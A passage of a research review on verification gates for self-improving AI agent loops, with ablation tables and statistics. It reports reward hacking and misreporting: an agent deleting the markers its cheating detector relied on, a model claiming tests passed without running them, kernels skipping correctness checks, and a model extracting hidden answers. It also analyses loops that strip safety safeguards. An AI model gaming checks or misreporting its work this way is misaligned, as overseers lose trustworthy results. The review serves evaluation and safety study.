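Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiEvoSkill*, measured far larger effects. Their loop stores a skill as a graph of steps, decisions and constraints. Models from several companies propose edits to the graph and debate them, and then several models run the old and new skill on validation tasks. On the three benchmarks in the ablation, an edit had to meet five conditions:

1. No model's score falls by more than three points.
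2. The mean score rises by at least one point.
3. At least half of the models score no lower than before.
4. A program finds that the graph is well formed, with no cycles and no unreachable steps.
5. Models that review the order of the steps find no serious error, such as a missing prerequisite.

Du and colleagues removed one condition at a time. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the agent's planned steps match a reference plan.

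| Condition removed | WikiHow | ToolAlpaca | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.58 | 53.88 | 34.77 |
| Limit on any model's loss | 42.32 | 45.95 | 30.53 |
| Mean gain | 41.23 | 45.40 | 30.11 |
| Half of the models no worse | 40.84 | 47.06 | 31.35 |
| Well-formed graph | 49.07 | 46.88 | 33.31 |
| Order of the steps | 53.19 | 49.02 | 33.24 |

Every removal lowered every score, but each score comes from one random seed, and the test sets have only 52, 18 and 26 tasks.

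The size of the drops is also hard to explain. Removing the limit on any one model's loss lowered the final skill's WikiHow score by 13 points, even though an edit still had to raise the mean validation score by at least a point. The resulting score is well below the 53.04 of Trace2Skill, which has no validation gate. This loop's edits may be unusually risky and require every check, or some of the runs may have gone badly.

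Du and colleagues didn't run the loop with all five conditions off, and they don't report a score for the starting skill. The results therefore can't show how much the whole gate adds, or whether the loops with weaker gates left the skill worse than it started.

### High scores without a test of the gate

SkillOpt, the loop that edits a single skill file, has some of the highest scores in this literature but no direct test of its gate. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with SkillOpt. Choosing the best rival method for each benchmark gives an average of 76.9%. SkillOpt was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness.

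Yang and colleagues ran several ablations, each of which changed one part of the loop:

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No limit on edits per step | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No list of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No longer-term advice for the agent or the editing model | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

They conclude that the gains are sensitive to validation gating, but they report no run without the gate. In a summary for Microsoft, Yang and colleagues write that the ablations "confirm that the controls do the work". They cite two ablations, which are the last two in the table.

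The list of rejected edits is still relevant because the gate produces it. If the list has a real effect, verification helps both by blocking bad edits and by giving the proposer a record of what has failed. The evidence for this is thin. On LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, what appears to be the same default setting scored 61.3% in these ablations and 56.5% in another, so a difference of two or three points on LiveMath could be noise.

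With the same gate, a stronger proposer led to larger gains in all four comparisons. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4-nano gained 19.0 points when GPT-5.5 wrote the edits and 11.9 when it wrote its own. In the other three comparisons, the difference was between 1.9 and 4.9 points.

### What one rollback saved

Another way to judge a gate is to measure the test-set performance of the versions it rejected. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this once. Its agent, ZhuLong-SE, writes scripts for chip-design software with poorly documented commands. After each round of training tasks, the loop stores lessons such as commands that worked and mistakes to avoid. The gate keeps the round's lessons unless accuracy on 20 validation tasks falls by more than five points from the previous round.

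These are the mean accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Version | Validation | Test (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No stored knowledge | – | 66.0% ± 7.2 |
| After round 1 | 81.0% ± 8.2 | 78.0% ± 9.9 |
| After round 2 | 88.0% ± 2.7 | 80.0% ± 3.1 |
| After round 3 | 80.0% ± 3.5 | 75.5% ± 6.7 |
| Human-written skills and rules | – | 77.5% ± 5.3 |

The gate rolled back the third round, and the test scores suggest that the rollback helped. The rejected version scored 4.5 points lower than the version the gate kept, a difference of about two tasks out of 40. The standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points, so chance could explain it. The rejected version still scored 9.5 points higher than the agent with no stored knowledge, so a loop that kept all three rounds would have retained about two thirds of the 14-point gain.

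Liu and colleagues built the store only once, so the five runs measure variation only in the agent that used it. They also didn't continue from the third round without the gate, so it isn't known whether a fourth round would have repaired or added to the damage.

The loop checks its evidence as well as its scores. The agent sometimes reports success on a task it has failed, so the loop replaces the agent's report with the result of a hidden test before drawing any lesson. Liu and colleagues switched this check off and reprocessed the records of 24 failed tasks. For 12 of them, the loop then stored at least one false lesson marked as verified. This is good evidence that the check keeps false lessons out of the store, but they didn't measure how much those lessons would have lowered accuracy.

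Sound lessons could also hurt performance if the agent received them at the wrong time. Validation accuracy was 88.0% when the agent looked up warnings about past mistakes after making an error, but 80.0% when it was given them before starting a task. According to Liu and colleagues, a task's description doesn't predict which mistake the agent will make, so most of the early warnings were irrelevant.

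### How much the verifier's quality matters

An inaccurate verifier may be little better than none. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProRefine* with a method that rewrites the prompt for one question while a small model is answering it. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, first checks the small model's ordinary answer, and the rewriting starts only if the larger model marks that answer wrong.

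Pandita and colleagues compared this with a version that has no verifier, and so rewrites the prompt for every question, and with a perfect verifier that uses the answer key. These are the results (%) for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | No verifier | Model as verifier | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 65 | 75 | 72 | 85 |
| Word sorting | 10 | 47 | 32 | 53 |
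| GSM8K | 80.9 | 79.7 | 86.6 | 90.4 |
| SVAMP (math word problems) | 86.9 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 92.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 56.3 | 34.3 | 55.1 | 59.8 |

On the algebra questions, rewriting every prompt did great damage, and the verifier prevented nearly all of it by leaving most of the right answers alone. On word sorting, the verifier hindered improvement. Only 10% of the first answers were right, so rewriting could do little harm, but the verifier approved many of the wrong ones, so they were never rewritten.

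Pandita and colleagues tested three small models on the five datasets. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy averaged 56.5% with the ordinary prompt, 61.0% with no verifier, 65.7% with the model as verifier and 73.6% with the perfect verifier. Using the model as verifier beat using none in 12 combinations, and the perfect verifier beat the model in all 15. On average, the model's verification raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but its mistakes left accuracy 7.9 points below the perfect verifier's result.

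This experiment isolates the verifier's effect better than most, because everything else stays the same. But the verifier decides whether to try a rewrite, and nothing checks the resulting answer. The new prompt is also used for only one question, so a mistake does less harm than in a loop that keeps its edits.

### Large gains without scoring the edits

The best evidence against scoring every edit comes from Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (not the group behind Branch2Skill). Their method, ELITE, improves the source code of a coding agent without running any new version on a benchmark task. Each generation works like this:

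1. A model reads the agent's code and proposes several improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. It builds each improvement separately on a copy of the same agent.
3. A program discards copies that don't compile, import correctly or keep the required interfaces.
4. A model reads the remaining copies, works out which mechanisms overlap or conflict, and rewrites a compatible set of them as one new agent.
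5. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its tool calls and main routine.

On 60 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the agent improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two methods that score candidates on tasks did slightly better but took longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, a lead of less than one task, and took 8.8 times as long. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3%, a lead of less than two tasks, and took 3.2 times as long.

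So task scores aren't necessary for a large improvement, at least in this setting. But ELITE still has a verification stage, and performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed its checks. ELITE also differs from the other two methods in more than the gate. It combines parts of several candidates, while the other two use scores to decide which agents to develop further. Combining good ideas may make up for not knowing which candidate is best.

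The Notary also admitted edits without measuring their effects but, unlike ELITE, produced no visible improvement. One likely reason is that the Notary's edits were written rules, which a model can ignore, whereas a change to an agent's code takes effect whenever that code runs.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, who built the Notary, also cite a finding by Tomar that standard changes recover about 90% of a self-improving loop's gain. If that holds widely, a loop should have to beat an agent that already has those changes, because beating the original agent is too easy. The other experiments give mixed support. In the chip-design study, human-written skills and rules provided 11.5 of the 14.0 points the loop gained. For SkillOpt with GPT-5.5, expert-written skills provided about 63% of the average gain, but the share was 91% on questions about scanned documents and only 3% on advanced mathematics.

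### When a strict gate traps the search

Some improvements need two edits that don't help separately. Suppose a coding agent would do better with a new search tool. One edit adds the tool, and another tells the agent to use it. A gate that tests each edit alone and keeps only those that raise the agent's score will reject both. The first edit changes nothing by itself, and the second lowers the score because the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist.

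Accepting ties solves this example if the tool comes first. RSEA does this with two versions of its text. Let $v$ be the validation score, $s$ the working version, $s^*$ the best version so far and $s'$ the new candidate. Then

$$s \leftarrow s' \ \text{ if } v(s') \ge v(s), \qquad s^* \leftarrow s' \ \text{ if } v(s') > v(s^*).$$

New edits start from $s$, but only $s^*$ goes into use. The search can therefore move to a version with a tied score without replacing the best one.

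Ties aren't enough if the first step makes things worse. For example, replacing a long list of special cases with one general method may lower the score until later edits adjust the method. There are several ways to let such a change through:

- **Test edits together.** SkillOpt's bundles can contain both the tool and the instruction, and ELITE combines several mechanisms before its final check.
- **Allow small losses.** ZhuLong-SE's gate does this, but small losses can add up over several rounds. Keeping a copy of the best version would limit that risk.
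- **Keep several versions.** The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and can return to an older one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, so a mediocre agent that leads to good ones can survive. SkillNEO doesn't always keep the best version either.

All of these cost something. Extra versions need extra runs, and a tolerant gate lets in more useless edits.

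It isn't clear how often strict gates cause real loops to get stuck, because none of these experiments varied only the gate's strictness. SkillOpt gained 29.3 points on the mathematics questions from a single accepted update despite its strict gate, though a looser gate might have led to a larger gain. A sensible compromise is to let the search build on some versions that a strict gate would reject, and apply the strict gate only when choosing which version to put into use.

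### Higher averages or fewer bad outcomes?

The evidence that verification reduces bad outcomes is stronger than the evidence that it raises average scores. The most direct comparisons of average scores found small gains of 0.6 points for RSEA and 1.7 to 3.5 points for Xu and colleagues' gate, which penalised regressions. The larger score drops in MultiEvoSkill come from single runs on small test sets.

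A skill can severely lower a model's accuracy, and this is hard to predict from the skill's text. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a skill for OfficeQA without testing it. The skill raised GPT-5.5's own accuracy from 33.1% to 51.7% but lowered GPT-5.4's from 50.0% to 20.4%. A human expert's skill for ALFWorld likewise raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83.6% to 91.8% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1% to 56.7%.

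Even a small validation set would catch failures like these. If results on 24 tasks are independent, a skill that lowers accuracy from 50.0% to 20.4% would beat the old version only about 1% of the time, so the greedy rule would almost always reject it. A gate that often keeps useless edits can therefore still be good at blocking very harmful ones.

Blocking very harmful edits also raises the average result if such edits are common. On the algebra questions in ProRefine, where unchecked rewriting badly hurt results, the verifier added about 21 points for two of the three models. On ALFWorld, where RSEA's text was useful even without the validation tasks, the gate could add almost nothing. A gate should matter most when the proposer is unreliable, the model is unfamiliar, or the agent already works well and a bad edit could lower its performance further.

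This conclusion relies more on individual failures and simple probability than on direct measurement. To measure the benefit properly, someone would have to run a complete loop many times with and without a gate, on equal budgets, and compare the worst results as well as the averages.

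## Can a proposer satisfy the verifier without improving anything?

An edit that passes by luck will often fail if the gate tests it again. But an edit can also pass because the verifier has a flaw, such as a test suite that never runs one of the program's functions. This kind of edit passes on every rerun, so a significance test won't stop it.

A proposer can exploit a flaw in the verifier without intending to, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it is a real improvement. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw. A program search that tries 3,000 independent candidates then has a 95% chance of producing at least one that does. If the loop keeps the highest scorer, that candidate may well win, because a false score can be far higher than any real improvement could achieve.

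### When half of the accepted edits are useless

Suppose 5% of proposed edits help, and the verifier accepts all of these and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 50 helpful edits and about 48 useless ones. Nearly half of the accepted edits are therefore useless, even though the verifier classifies about 95% of all proposals correctly.

If the proposer learns from past verdicts, the result depends on whether the verifier's errors are random. If they are, the proposer can't learn anything from them, and the next useless edit still has a 5% chance of being accepted. But the verifier may instead always accept one kind of useless edit that initially makes up 5% of useless edits. A proposer that imitates earlier successes will then write more edits of that kind, even if it can't identify why they passed.

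Suppose half of the proposer's useless edits eventually exploit the flaw in the verifier. Real improvements may also become rarer, since the loop can fix each fault only once.

| Out of 1,000 proposals | Helpful edits accepted | Useless edits accepted | Share of accepted edits that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| After learning | 50 | 475 | 10% |
| After learning, when only 1% of proposals help | 10 | 495 | 2% |

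The verifier is the same in all three rows, so its error rate on early edits would have given no warning.

Learning is more direct when the scores change a model's weights. The AI company Poolside describes such a case in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Over one weekend of training, its model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, and Poolside traced the increase to an exploit.

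### Speed-ups that weren't real

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a loop that rewrites kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) to make them faster. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts could not verify the claimed speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana acknowledged the problem.

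Later that year, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the company measured how much such flaws can matter. They ran a loop on 200 tasks from KernelBench, which compares a kernel's output and speed with those of reference code. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from flawed tasks, though part of the speed-up on those tasks may have been real. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

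This loop's design makes it easy for a flaw to spread. In each round, the proposer receives up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel with a fake 50-fold speed-up would come last, as the best example to follow, and a real 1.5-fold speed-up would look poor beside it.

Even a very small flaw in a verifier can let incorrect work pass. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, reports that KernelBench accepted some kernels that computed only part of the answer. Changing the order in which the evaluator ran the kernel and the reference code fixed the problem.

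### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a loop in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, produced a clearer example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to fix a fault in the agent's underlying model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text, although no tool had run. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

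To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on three tasks, scored it from 0 to 2, and let the loop run for 150 iterations.

One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, through a series of edits that improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The underlying fault remained, but a gate that kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept this one.

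Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agent while it edited itself. They found that this kind of hacking happened more often when the functions were visible, so hiding them reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. The detector depended on a log that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Researchers in automated program repair knew about this problem before language models wrote patches. They call a patch *plausible* if it passes its tests, and in 2015 Qi and colleagues drew attention to plausible patches that were wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu looked for such patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects.

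In one issue, an algebra library rejected ordinary points under a certain setting because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. One tool's patch instead turned the check off under that setting. This removed the false error and passed the benchmark's tests, but the library would then also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

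SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests on plausible patches from three tools, meaning patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and 7.8% failed. They also had a model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so they examined 77 of these differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches are wrong.

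A review by the projects' own maintainers found a much larger gap. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 model-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

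The 11% is probably closer to the share of patches that don't work, because the maintainers also rejected working code for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they couldn't respond to comments as a human developer would. The review therefore establishes only that passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is acceptable, not that models can't write acceptable patches.

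### Tests that reject correct solutions

Verifiers also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that gave the function any other name failed at once.

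METR's maintainers found much less of this. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. OpenAI also counted faulty problems, while METR counted valid patches that had failed, and a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong. With only 27 issues, the true rate behind METR's result could also be as high as 19%.

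OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, models supervised by a researcher classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

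Yet the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed a requirement that the task didn't state, worked it out from the project's conventions, or found or remembered the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

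This weakens the evidence for ELITE, Ren and colleagues' coding agent, which reached 85.6% on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks without scoring its edits. If broken tasks are as common among those 60 as in the whole set, about 18 are broken and ELITE passed at least nine of them. Most of its gain of more than 25 points may still be real, but some could come from getting better at passing faulty tests.

In a gate, overly strict tests also waste validation tasks. On 40 sound tasks, an edit that fixes a quarter of them and breaks none produces about ten wins, enough to pass PACE's betting test. If the tests for 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution, the same edit produces about seven wins, one short of what PACE requires. Yet an edit that prompts the agent to recall a project's published fix could pass easily, even though it would not help with an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

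### How to score an agent that cheats

An evaluator that detects an exploit still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

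METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. This horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half of the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
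| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

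How a gate counts cheating can reverse its decision. Suppose the current agent solves 20 of 40 tasks honestly, and an edited version solves 18 honestly and cheats on another six. The edited version wins 24 to 20 if cheating counts as success, but loses 18 to 20 if it counts as failure. If the gate leaves out the six attempts, the edited version solves 18 of 34, or 53%, and narrowly beats the current agent's 50%.

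For a gate, counting cheating as failure seems best, because the other two rules can reward an edit for making the agent cheat. But a gate can penalise only the cheating it detects, so over many rounds it could favour edits that make cheating harder to notice. METR raises a similar concern about training, where a drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that future models have learned to evade detection.

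### Making a verifier harder to exploit

The safest verifier has no flaws for a proposer to exploit, like the exact check on FunSearch's sets of points. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers with formal ones at the top and a model's self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with verifiers nearer the top. Agents' tasks rarely allow an exact check, so their verifiers need other protection.

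The first step is to prevent the proposer from altering the verifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their experiment shows that this part has to include the logs, clocks and other records that the verdict depends on. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels, applies this principle to measuring speed. A kernel gets credit only if the evaluator can validate its output and confirm that the measured time belongs to that kernel.

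Hidden tests make it harder for a proposer to write an edit aimed at particular answers, whereas leakage filters can only try to catch such edits after they are written. But the tests have to be inaccessible to the proposer as well as absent from its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse, as any validation set does.

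A combination of checks can catch flaws that nobody has thought of. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, checks during the run and a model's review of the code together flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit used less precise arithmetic than the task called for. Others interfered with the timing or replayed stored answers. The count doesn't include any exploits that both kinds of check missed.

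In the earlier example, 50 helpful edits and about 48 useless ones pass the first verifier. A second check that catches 80% of the useless edits but also rejects 20% of the helpful ones would leave 40 helpful and about ten useless edits, so 81% of the accepted edits would help. After the proposer has learned to exploit the first verifier, the same check would leave 40 helpful and 95 useless edits, and only 30% would help. Both percentages would be lower if the two checks' errors were correlated.

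An error rate of 20% is realistic for a model that reads code. Lange and colleagues tuned three such verifiers, which were 73% to 82% accurate on small sets of correct and incorrect kernels. But those sets contained ordinary programming errors, and a deliberate or accidental exploit could be harder to recognise.

A second benchmark is also a useful check, because an exploit that works on one evaluator often fails on another. This is how Poolside noticed that something was wrong. The same check supports the Darwin Gödel Machine's main results. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of tasks on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that the run had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An exploit specific to SWE-bench probably would not have doubled the Polyglot score.

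Human review of a random sample is good at finding common failures. If half of the accepted edits are useless, a competent reviewer who checks 20 of them will almost certainly notice. But a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing at least one edit that exploits a flaw if 1% of accepted edits do so. Reviewing the largest gains also makes sense, since exploits often produce implausible scores. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed-up makes sense.

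Models can do some of this reviewing, but they may miss the flaws that matter most here, which are tests so thin that they let an incomplete solution pass. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the human engineers judged thin tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the models, working with a researcher, found this in 4.1%.

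## What harm can pass a verifier that works as designed?

A verifier with no exploitable flaw can still let a harmful edit through, because the gate accepts or rejects edits based only on what the verifier measures. Suppose an agent that clears out old files has an instruction to ask the owner before it deletes anything. An edit that removes this instruction saves a step, so the agent finishes more tasks. The improvement is real and carries over to new tasks. But if none of the validation tasks includes a file that somebody still needs, nothing in the results will cause the gate to reject the edit.

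*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows that adding tasks that can reveal the harm often fails as a remedy when an agent has several overlapping safeguards.

### Overlapping safeguards

One of their two test environments is AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Gmail and Amazon. The agent's notes hold login details for these apps. Some tasks contain a trap, in which the note for the relevant app holds another user's working password. The task never requires that password. The harness starts with four written safeguards:

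- **Owner labels:** each note names the user it belongs to.
- **Password matching:** the agent may use a password from the notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the requester's.
- **General rule:** the agent must never act on another person's account.

A program records harm whenever the agent uses or changes the other user's account. So and colleagues measured the share of trap tasks that ended in harm for all 16 subsets of the safeguards, mainly with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These are seven of the subsets, with the results for a weaker model, Qwen3-30B:

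| Safeguards in the harness | Harm with DeepSeek | Harm with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 13.3% |
| Password matching only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| General rule only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

A harness counts as protected if harm occurs in at most 5% of trap tasks. Its *margin* is the smallest number of safeguards that it would have to lose before harm exceeds that limit. If $T$ is the current set of safeguards and $h(T')$ is the harm rate with only the subset $T'$ in place, then

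$$m(T)=\min\{\,|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\ h(T')>0.05\,\}.$$

With DeepSeek, either owner labels or password matching is enough on its own, so the full harness has a margin of two, meaning the loop has to delete both before the harness is unprotected. That margin depends on the 5.8% in the table, which is barely over the limit. With a limit of 10%, the margin would be three.

So and colleagues call a deletion *masked* if the remaining safeguards still protect the harness. The agent behaves almost as before, but it may have less protection against the next loss. *Masked erosion* is the gradual loss of safety margin through such deletions.

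### What an audit can detect

The loops usually tested each edit on 40 tasks, of which about four contained a trap. After a masked deletion, harm occurs in at most 5% of trap tasks, so an audit of four such tasks reveals new harm with a probability of at most

$$1-0.95^4\approx 19\%.$$

The measured harm was lower still. Masked deletions in AppWorld added harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks, and an audit of four trap tasks would detect it about 6% of the time. An audit would need about 200 trap tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.8 percentage points.

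Small audits can also fail when safeguards don't overlap. So and colleagues built a variant of their other environment in which exactly one safeguard blocked each kind of trap. Five of six loops still lost protection under a gate that rejected any new harm in its batch, because the batch's four trap tasks rarely included the kind that the deleted safeguard blocked. With 120 audit runs for each version, the gate rejected every harmful deletion. In AppWorld, where the safeguards overlap, an audit of the same size also kept all six loops protected, but five of them ended with a margin of only one.

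### Safeguards lost by chance

The study ran 411 loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of them, the proposer deleted one randomly chosen safeguard per round, for up to eight rounds. These loops measure which deletions a gate lets through, but not how often a real proposer would suggest them.

In AppWorld, the safeguards had little effect on DeepSeek's success at ordinary tasks, so most differences in score were noise. The greedy rule accepted 48% of the deletions, while the paired test accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. None of the six loops with the paired test lost protection. The greedy loops' final harnesses solved 35.8% of ordinary test tasks, which was no improvement on the original's 40.0%.

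The paired test slows this erosion but doesn't stop it. In projections by So and colleagues, a loop with the test has a 19% chance of being unprotected by round 64 and a 77% chance by round 200. The test also blocks most modest improvements. When the researchers replayed an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points, the paired test accepted it 8% of the time and the greedy rule accepted it 96% of the time.

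### Safeguards that reduce the score

A significance test can't protect a safeguard if removing it truly raises the score. A study by So and colleagues examined this in OpsSim, a simulated computer service where an agent clears old cache entries and locks. In the trap tasks, the agent's notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete something still in use. One of the four safeguards is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting.

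When the agent had only three steps per task, the safeguards used up steps it needed for the work. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. For DeepSeek and two other models, the instruction to ask the owner was the only safeguard that was enough on its own. When the proposer tried to remove that instruction from the full harness, the paired test accepted the deletion 15 times out of 20. The test was working correctly, because the deletion did improve task success.

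With four steps, the safeguards no longer reduced success. Next, So and colleagues had the owner fail to reply on a fixed share of tasks, which let them control how much this one safeguard reduced the score. The table shows how many of the six loops lost protection.

| Task success lost because of the safeguard | Greedy rule | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 | 0 |
| 3.3 points | 4 | 0 |
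| 8.3 points | 5 | 1 |
| 15.0 points | 3 | 6 |
| 31.7 points | 5 | 4 |

The paired test protected the harness well when the safeguard had little effect on success, but it did no better than the greedy rule when the effect was 15 points or more.

Larger batches made this worse because they gave the test more statistical power. When the safeguard reduced success by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected, while all six with 40-task batches lost protection. Deleting the safeguard fixes about 15% of tasks and breaks none, so the deletion passes the paired test if it fixes at least five tasks in the batch. It is expected to fix three in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. By a binomial calculation, it passes about 17% of the time with 20 tasks and 74% with 40.

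More generally, let $g$ be the true average gain per task, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task, and $n$ the batch size. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the test accepts the deletion is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g\sqrt n}{\sigma}-1.645\right).$$

If the gain $g$ is zero, the batch size $n$ doesn't affect this chance. If $g$ is positive, the chance rises towards 100% as $n$ grows, whether the gain comes from better work or from skipping a safety check.

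The contrast between no losses and six probably overstates the effect of batch size. A simulator that So and colleagues fixed before the runs predicted that about two of the six loops with 20-task batches would lose protection. With batches of 120, five of six loops lost protection even when the safeguard reduced success by only 3.3 points. But those batches drew repeatedly from 60 ordinary tasks, and the test counted repeated tasks as separate evidence.

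In 18 further loops, DeepSeek could rewrite the AppWorld harness freely and was usually asked to make it cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard but often weakened one. One proposed rewrite limited the account check to cases where the agent was already unsure who owned the note. With this version as the only safeguard, the agent caused harm in 63% of trap tasks, compared with 38% under the original wording. The loops accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so the gate correctly accepted them as performance improvements.

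### When the model changes

An operator may later run the same harness with a different model, perhaps because the provider retires the old one or a smaller model costs less. The new model then has only the safeguards that the loop kept. In one AppWorld loop, the gate rejected any deletion that caused new harm on a trap task in the batch. It accepted deletions of the account check, the owner labels and the general rule, in that order, because no new harm appeared. It then rejected all five attempts to delete password matching, the last safeguard.

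With this final harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of test runs, within the 5% limit. Qwen3-30B misused them in 57.5%, although it had misused none in 80 runs with the original harness. The earlier table suggests this is because password matching alone had no effect on Qwen3-30B, which caused harm in 60% of trap tasks with or without it. Owner labels and password matching were interchangeable for DeepSeek but not for Qwen3-30B, the weaker model.

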